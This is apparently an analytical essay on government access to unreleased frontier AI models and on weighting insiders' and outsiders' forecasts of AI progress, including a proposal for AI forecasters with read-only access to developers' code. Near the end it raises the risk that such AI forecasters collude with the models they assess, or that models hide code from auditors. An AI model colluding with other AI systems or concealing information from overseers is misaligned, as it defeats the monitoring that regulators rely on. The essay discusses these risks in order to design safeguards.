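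Outsiders know little about how these reviews work. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes growing concern about the lack of transparency around the administration's AI security framework.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let regulators request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is more than the 2023 order required. But Kwon and Casper point out that the bill's penalties apply only when a company releases a model. Officials would also have to know which companies to ask.

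Congressional committees can already subpoena documents about unreleased models if the inquiry serves a legislative purpose, and they can publish what they receive. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, so they will choose the committee chairs from January. But a company can resist a subpoena for a long time. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site, over sex trafficking. In August 2016 a court ordered the company to comply, and the subcommittee published its findings in January 2017, 15 months after the subpoena. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double almost four times in 15 months.

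### Britain's access by agreement

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. Leading developers let it test their models before release, but no law requires them to. According to Bloomberg, the institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

The institute's position became less secure in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it access to Claude Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The White House's request to withhold new models became public later that month. On October 12 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. He said he was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but added that a country relying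 on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The arrangement seems to have held since then. In a parliamentary answer on December 3, printed in *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the government said the institute was still testing the most capable models before deployment. But the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's access without anyone breaking a law.

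In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence in October. One possible question in its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), was whether the law should require safety testing before release.

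### The request for METR's unredacted report

Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 asking for the full version of METR's report on the company's research. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company until December 4 to supply it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In her reply, White cited commercial sensitivity but did not explain individual redactions. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and was still assessing the trade-off between secrecy and verification.

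Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, now asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that the committee should see the material even though commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish it. This request is harder to refuse, because rivals could not read a copy that the committee kept secret. Anthropic might still worry that the copy would leak or that the committee would later publish it.

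House of Commons committees have a formal power to demand documents, but they struggle to enforce it. The Commons last fined someone in 1666. The power works best when the person holding the documents is in Britain. In November 2018, a committee investigating Facebook learned that the founder of an American software company was visiting London and had access to internal Facebook documents from a lawsuit. Parliament sent an official to his hotel, and he eventually handed over the documents. The committee published about 250 pages of them the following month, although a Californian court had sealed them.

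Anthropic has staff in Britain, but they may not have the unredacted report. Even if Byrne gets a confidential copy, forecasters won't be able to read it. They could still learn something if the committee said publicly whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions.

### How the three systems compare

| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Developers must answer requests and give access, or risk large fines | Testing by agreement, with export controls as leverage; Congress can issue subpoenas | Testing by agreement; Commons committees can demand papers but struggle to enforce this |
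| Reach over unreleased models | Disputed | If a company submits them or Congress demands documents | If a company submits them |
| Technical staff | New scientific adviser; power to appoint outside experts | Testers at the Commerce Department's center | The best-funded government testing body |
| Speed | About five months from the summer incidents to possible investigations | Reviews before release; a contested subpoena can take more than a year | Tests before release; committee deadlines of a week, which a company can miss |

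The best-funded testers work for a government that can't compel developers to admit them. The Commission has that power over developers, but it still has to build up its ability to check what they say. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups and researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

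Technical skill also affects how useful a legal power is. An official will learn much more by asking for the capability scores of every model that a company's staff used in the past 90 days than by asking whether its models are safe, because the company will answer the second question with a long, reassuring document. METR's staff knew what to ask for partly because they had spent years running capability tests themselves.

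Voluntary agreements can also reveal things that legal demands would miss. A company that trusts its testers may show them things they would not have known to request, whereas one facing a fine will probably have its lawyers check every answer. Even so, a company may agree because of the threat of legal action.

### What forecasters can infer from official actions

Most of what officials learn stays confidential, so forecasters often have to infer it from what governments do. They can do this only when a government's actions depend on what its officials have seen.

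Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has an alarming ability, then learns that the government has delayed the model's release. If officials delay 80% of models with such an ability and 20% of the others, she should raise her estimate to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If they delay every model, she should leave it at 30%. The White House's request to keep models from British testers was closer to the second case, because the official said the policy applied to all new frontier models.

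On November 16, the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The forum's members include companies and civil society groups. Forecasters would benefit if the office published a version of that briefing.

The British institute already publishes some of its findings. The first edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests and estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Because one team had tested several companies' models, forecasters could compare the results more easily than scores from different system cards. But the institute sees most models shortly before release, so its reports may miss models that companies don't release.

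### Bank stress tests as a precedent

Anthropic has compared METR's embedded staff to bank examiners. Examiners' findings are normally confidential, but in 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators tested how the 19 largest banks would cope with a deeper recession and published the estimated losses for each. They found that ten needed to raise a total of about $75 billion.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later studied how share prices had reacted. Investors had largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but they learned more from the results about how large the shortfalls were. Outside forecasters of AI are in a somewhat similar position. They can usually tell which companies are ahead and that internal models are better than public ones, but they have trouble estimating by how much.

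A similar exercise for AI could have officials run the same tests on each developer's best internal model on a fixed date, then publish the results after a delay. Developers would have less room to choose flattering measures. The exercise would be harder to do well than a bank stress test, because banks report losses in dollars, while most AI tests have a maximum score. The American regulators could compel the banks to take part. Of the three governments, only the EU might have that power over AI developers, and only if the Act covers internal models.

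### Official forecasts

Officials could also publish forecasts without revealing the evidence behind them. The US Department of Agriculture similarly asks thousands of farmers about their crops, keeps each answer confidential, and publishes monthly forecasts of the national harvest during the growing season. A national total reveals almost nothing about any one farm. A total for the handful of frontier AI developers would reveal much more about each company, but a forecast for 2028 would reveal little about any company's current model.

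The British institute could ask its staff the same questions that the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel, and publish the staff's median answers. If officials who had tested unreleased models expected some milestone in 2028 and the panel expected it in 2030, the panelists would have a good reason to reconsider. Over several years, the results would also show whether official access made forecasts more accurate.

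A government agency could also measure the error that outside forecasters share. It could ask them to estimate ten facts about the best internal models, compare the answers with confidential data, and publish only the average error in months. If outsiders were four months behind, everyone could adjust for it. Repeating the exercise would show whether the gap was growing, without revealing any company's score.

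But governments have their own biases. An agency that depends on companies' goodwill might avoid publishing findings that embarrass them. Ministers might want to exaggerate a national industry's lead or play down a danger they have done little about. Governments could reduce these biases by recording officials' forecasts before ministers see them and publishing the full range of answers.

Early access to official figures would also be valuable to traders, especially now that Anthropic's shares are on the stock market. In 1905, a Department of Agriculture statistician leaked cotton figures to speculators. The department still keeps staff who prepare its most sensitive crop reports in a locked area, without phones or internet access, until publication.

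## How much weight to give outsiders' forecasts

Most people will never see the information that AI companies withhold or that governments can demand from them. They have to rely on the forecasts that insiders and outsiders publish, and decide how much to trust each group when the two disagree.

### Combining two forecasts

In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts so that the result has the smallest expected squared error. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review the method and its successors. It needs the variance of each group's errors (the average squared error, if the group is right on average) and their covariance, which is positive when the two groups tend to miss in the same direction. The formula for the insiders' weight is:

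insider weight = (outsider variance − covariance) / (insider variance + outsider variance − 2 × covariance)

Outsiders get the rest.

Suppose insiders' predicted dates for some advance have a standard error of two years, outsiders' have a standard error of three, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variances are 4 and 9, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 3, or 3. Insiders then get (9 − 3)/(4 + 9 − 6), or 86%, of the weight. If they predict the start of 2028 and outsiders predict the start of 2031, the combined forecast is about June 2028.

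That calculation assumes insiders are right on average. Their shares, their colleagues and the way companies hire may push their forecasts earlier, but nobody knows by how much. One way to represent this doubt is to add an independent bias, with a standard deviation of two years, to the insiders' error. Their variance rises from 4 to 8 and the covariance stays at 3, so their weight falls to 6/11, or about 55%. The combined forecast moves almost a year later, to about May 2029, even though neither group's own forecast has changed.

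A reader should correct a known bias directly instead of giving the forecast less weight. If insiders' dates have been one year too early on average, the reader should add a year to their forecast and leave its weight unchanged. Lowering the weight to 55% would leave 55% of the bias in the result. Bates and Granger advised checking forecasts for bias and correcting it before combining them, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). If insiders are a year too early, give or take two years, the reader should add the year and then use the 55% weight.

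### How far to trust the formula

The formula assumes that future errors will be about as large as past ones. It also treats early and late errors as equally bad. A government preparing for automated AI research might lose much more by being two years late than two years early, so it could reasonably lean towards the earlier date.

The weights depend heavily on the correlation. In the example without bias, a correlation of 0.3 gives insiders 77% of the weight, and a correlation of two-thirds gives them all of it. We would expect the second case if insiders knew everything outsiders know and used it perfectly, because outsiders' forecasts would then add nothing. A correlation of 0.5 implies that outsiders have some evidence or judgment that insiders lack.

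No one has measured these quantities for AI forecasts. This is a common problem, and Wang and colleagues report that simple averages often beat more sophisticated weights in practice. In the example with an uncertain bias, the typical error is 2.39 years with the best weights and 2.40 with equal weights. Without the bias, the errors are 1.96 and 2.18 years. A reader who seriously doubts both groups therefore loses very little accuracy by weighting them equally. The formula is more useful for finding questions on which one group deserves far more than half the weight.

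### Evidence that both groups share

Many surveys average their participants' answers. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, notes that this is the best method when people draw on independent and equally good sources. But people who forecast AI mostly read the same papers and test results, and an average counts that evidence again for every person who used it.

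In a hypothetical panel of nine outsiders and one insider, the public evidence points to 2032, so the outsiders all forecast 2032. The insider also has private evidence that points to 2028 and is just as informative, so she forecasts 2030, the best forecast anyone could make from both. The panel's average is 2031.8 because it gives the public evidence 95% of the weight. Giving the insider more weight helps, but *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight on a forecast applies to both the shared and the private evidence in it.

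Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, offer a way around this called pivoting. They ask each person for a forecast and for a guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts. People with private evidence expect others' forecasts to be closer to the public evidence than their own. The gap between the average guess and the average forecast therefore shows which way the private evidence points. The simplest version of pivoting moves the average forecast further in that direction by the same amount.

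Pivoting works well for insiders from different companies. Suppose the public evidence points to 2032, and four insiders each have private evidence that is as informative as the public evidence and points to 2028 on average. Each gives the two equal weight, so their average forecast is 2030. But each expects the others' private evidence to point, on average, to her own forecast, and expects them to average it with the public evidence. Their average guess about one another's forecasts is therefore 2031. Pivoting moves the average forecast one year away from that guess, to 2029. Someone who had seen all five pieces of evidence would forecast 2028.8.

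*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes doubling the correction, which in this small group would go slightly too far, to 2028. In data from 12 experiments, the original and doubled corrections both had lower errors than the simple average every time, but the gain was much smaller when the informed participants had all seen the same evidence. In one set of experiments, people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads. The original method reduced the error by 29% when each person had seen some private coin flips, but by only 8% when the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips.

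Employees of a single developer are more like that second group, so pivoting would suit an anonymous survey of staff from several developers, where the organizers can't tell who has seen what. If they can identify the insiders, they can report the insiders' forecasts separately. Palley and Soll also found that pivoting helped less when the true probability was close to 0 or 1, so it may do little for questions about events that are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

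*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that, for yes-or-no questions, chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no mostly knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and also expected to be outnumbered. More people said no than the group had predicted, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer, and it was correct. Across 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

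One could ask researchers at several developers whether AI has at least doubled the pace of research at any of them, and what share of respondents they expect to say yes. If 35% said yes and the average prediction was 20%, the method would choose yes. It suits this question because some respondents may already know the answer. It is less helpful for predicting the date of an event in the 2030s, because Prelec and colleagues claim only that it selects the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be incomplete or misleading.

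Both methods treat people who expect others to disagree with them as better informed, which could be a mistake here. If a developer's employees shared an exaggerated belief and knew that the public doubted it, they would give the same answers as if they had private evidence, and pivoting would make the bias worse. Respondents could also lie about what they expect others to say. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honesty, but a survey prize may not influence someone with $10 million in company shares.

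### What a company's claims reveal

Executives' remarks are harder to weigh than survey answers because executives often want something from their audience. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a better-informed speaker has somewhat different interests from the listener and lying carries no direct penalty, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth.

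Suppose the public thinks a company's research speed-up is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, and the company wants people to believe a figure 0.2 above the truth. If people believed exact figures, a company at 1.5 would say 1.7, so people would soon stop believing them. In the standard version of the model, the company can credibly say only whether its speed-up is above or below 1.6. People who hear "below" assume 1.3, and people who hear "above" assume 2.3. A company at exactly 1.6 wants people to believe 1.8, which is halfway between those figures, so either statement suits it equally well. Every other company does better by telling the truth about which side of 1.6 it is on. If the company wanted people to believe a figure at least 0.5 too high, they would learn nothing from its statement.

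A reader should therefore treat an executive's precise but unsupported figure as a rough range, and a wider one when the company has more to gain from exaggerating. A public statement can also be more credible than a private one if the speaker wants to mislead two audiences in opposite directions, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory. A developer may want investors to think its research is accelerating and regulators to think the acceleration is modest, but it can't easily convince both in one public statement. But a second audience can also make a speaker say nothing useful, even to people it would have told the truth in private.

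Statements deserve more weight than this model gives them when the speaker faces a penalty for lying. A false warning to investors carries legal risk, and outsiders can check a published proof. A remark in an interview usually has neither safeguard.

### What silence reveals

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a seller who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them. If disclosure is free and buyers can tell when the seller is hiding something, they should assume the worst, so the seller does best by revealing everything.

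To see why, imagine four developers whose models score 160, 170, 180 and 190 on an index, and who all want to look capable. If none of them published, people would assume each had the average score, 175, so the developer with 190 would gain by publishing. People would then assume an average of 170 for the other three, so the developer with 180 would publish too. The developer with 170 would publish for the same reason, and people could then infer that the one who hadn't published scored 160.

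A company's silence is much weaker evidence of a bad result if outsiders don't know whether the company has a result at all. Suppose half of all models would fail some safety test, and companies run the test on half of their models and publish every pass but no failures. Of every 100 models, 25 have a published pass. The other 75 include 25 that failed the test and 25 that would have failed it. Silence raises the chance that a model would fail from 50% to 67%. If companies tested every model, silence would raise it to 100%.

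A company may also withhold information because publishing it would help competitors. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report could hide a useful training method just as easily as an embarrassing result. To interpret a missing result, outsiders also have to know which results the company would consider good. A high score on a hacking test might attract some customers but alarm a regulator, so a missing score could be either high or low.

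Milgrom also examined a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The seller shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. The same assumption helps in reading advertisements for new models. In the earlier example, a company's model made gains on ten tests, and the company advertised only the four largest, which were between seven and ten points. A reader who knew about the other six tests might assume that their gains were spread evenly between zero and seven. She would then correctly estimate an average gain of 5.5 points across all ten.

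Outsiders can learn the most from a company's silence when it stops publishing results on a standard test that it reported for earlier models and evidently still runs. They can learn much less from silence about internal projects whose existence they can only guess at.

### Weights for four questions

The figures below are rough guesses, but they show why insiders deserve more weight on some questions than on others. The uncertain bias is expressed as a standard deviation, as in the example above, and any known bias should be subtracted first.

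| Question | Insiders' random error | Insiders' uncertain bias | Outsiders' error | Correlation of random errors | Insiders' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published score on a benchmark at the end of next year | 8 points | 3 points | 10 points | 0.5 | 65% |
| Current research speed-up at one developer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 81% |
| Date of fully automated AI research | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years | 0.5 | 55% |
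| Unemployment rate in five years | 3 points | 2 points | 2 points | 0.5 | 9% |

For benchmark scores, insiders at the leading company deserve the most weight shortly before a release, when they may already know the result. A year ahead, their advantage is smaller because a rival could have the best score by then. Outsiders who extend recent trends deserve more weight than general panels, which have often forecast scores that were too low. *AI forecasting two years in* describes commissioned forecasts of two benchmarks, in mathematics and academic knowledge, where the actual scores were far above what the forecasters had thought likely. Anyone using a panel with that record should raise its forecast before combining it with others, unless the panel has already adjusted for its past errors.

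Embedded evaluators' estimates of the current research speed-up should get the most weight, because these evaluators have seen much of the insiders' evidence and have less to gain from a high or low answer. Employees' estimates come next, though their sense of their own productivity is a poor guide to the company's overall pace. Outsiders can contribute more to explaining the cause of a speed-up, as Tadepalli did using a public economic model.

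Insiders' and outsiders' forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated deserve roughly equal weight. Insiders know more about the present pace, but the date also depends on obstacles that no one has reached yet. The outsiders' half should come mainly from people whose earlier technical forecasts were accurate. Averaging forecasts that share evidence can count that evidence twice. For example, averaging the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts with those of Anthropic's employees would double-count much of the same Anthropic data. A forecaster who relies on different evidence, such as how slowly AI learns tasks with little training data, would add more information.

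Economists and superforecasters should get most of the weight on employment, but insiders can help with one part of the question, how capable AI will be. Suppose insiders give a 70% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2029 and outsiders give 30%. With 55% of the weight on insiders, the combined probability is 52%. If economists expect unemployment of 9% with such AI and 5% without it, the overall forecast is 7.1%. It would be 7.8% using only the insiders' probability and 6.2% using only the outsiders'. The economists' own estimates of unemployment could easily differ by more than that 1.6-point gap.

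### AI forecasters with inside information

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that a government agency or outside body build several AI forecasters and give them read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. These forecasters would have the insiders' evidence without their financial stake. In the worked example, a forecaster like this might deserve a weight closer to 86% than 55%.

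Each AI forecaster would independently estimate the probability of specific dangers, such as a biological disaster or AI that improves itself, over the next one, three, six and 12 months. The estimates would assume that the company continued its current or planned research. If the probability passed a threshold, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development. The pause would end once the forecasters judged the risk of resuming low enough.

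The questions would have to be as precise as contracts on a prediction market. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without extra biological safeguards. The forecasters estimate the chance that the model substantially contributes to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

Abaluck would first test the AI forecasters on more frequent events. The forecasters would predict release dates, the scores of unreleased models and how much a new model could speed up the training of an older one. They would have to beat superforecasters or prediction markets that lacked the inside information. When Abaluck compared public forecasting records in June 2026, the best general models were about as good as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. Given how good specialized systems have become, forecasting skill now looks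 like less of an obstacle.

Keeping developers' information secret is harder. Anthropic could learn OpenAI's methods if a Claude model read OpenAI's code through an ordinary commercial service. Abaluck proposes running the forecasters in secure environments with no outgoing network connection and releasing only their probabilities, plus sealed explanations for regulators. But even probabilities can reveal sensitive information. A sudden rise in the chance that Anthropic will release a model this month would interest its rivals and shareholders, so an agency might have to delay publication.

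The forecasters might also collude with the models they were assessing. Abaluck suggests using models from several sources and not telling the developers which ones. This would help less if the models had learned from similar data and shared blind spots. Developers or their models might also hide information. Abaluck proposes audits and penalties, including criminal liability, but doubts that anyone can entirely prevent a model from hiding code.

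A good record on ordinary events would not prove that the forecasters could predict disasters. In 100 independent cases, a disaster with a 1% probability would happen about once and one with a 3% probability about three times, so even a long record could barely distinguish the two. The forecasts that mattered most would also be impossible to score, because if a high estimate led to a pause, nobody would learn what would have happened without the pause.

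Abaluck doesn't set a threshold for a pause, except to say that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. A forecast of what will happen if research continues doesn't show how much a pause would help. A 4% risk might fall to 1% if one company stopped, or stay at 4% because a rival was about to build the same thing. Abaluck accepts that regulators would ideally compare such alternatives, but thinks forecasts of them would depend heavily on the details of each policy.

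People could add to what the AI forecasters know. Abaluck suggests internal prediction markets in which employees receive money they must use to trade. The suggestion draws on *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* by Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), who want AI companies and donors to fund markets on the effects of AI. Developers could pilot Abaluck's scheme before any law required it, beginning with questions about their own next models.
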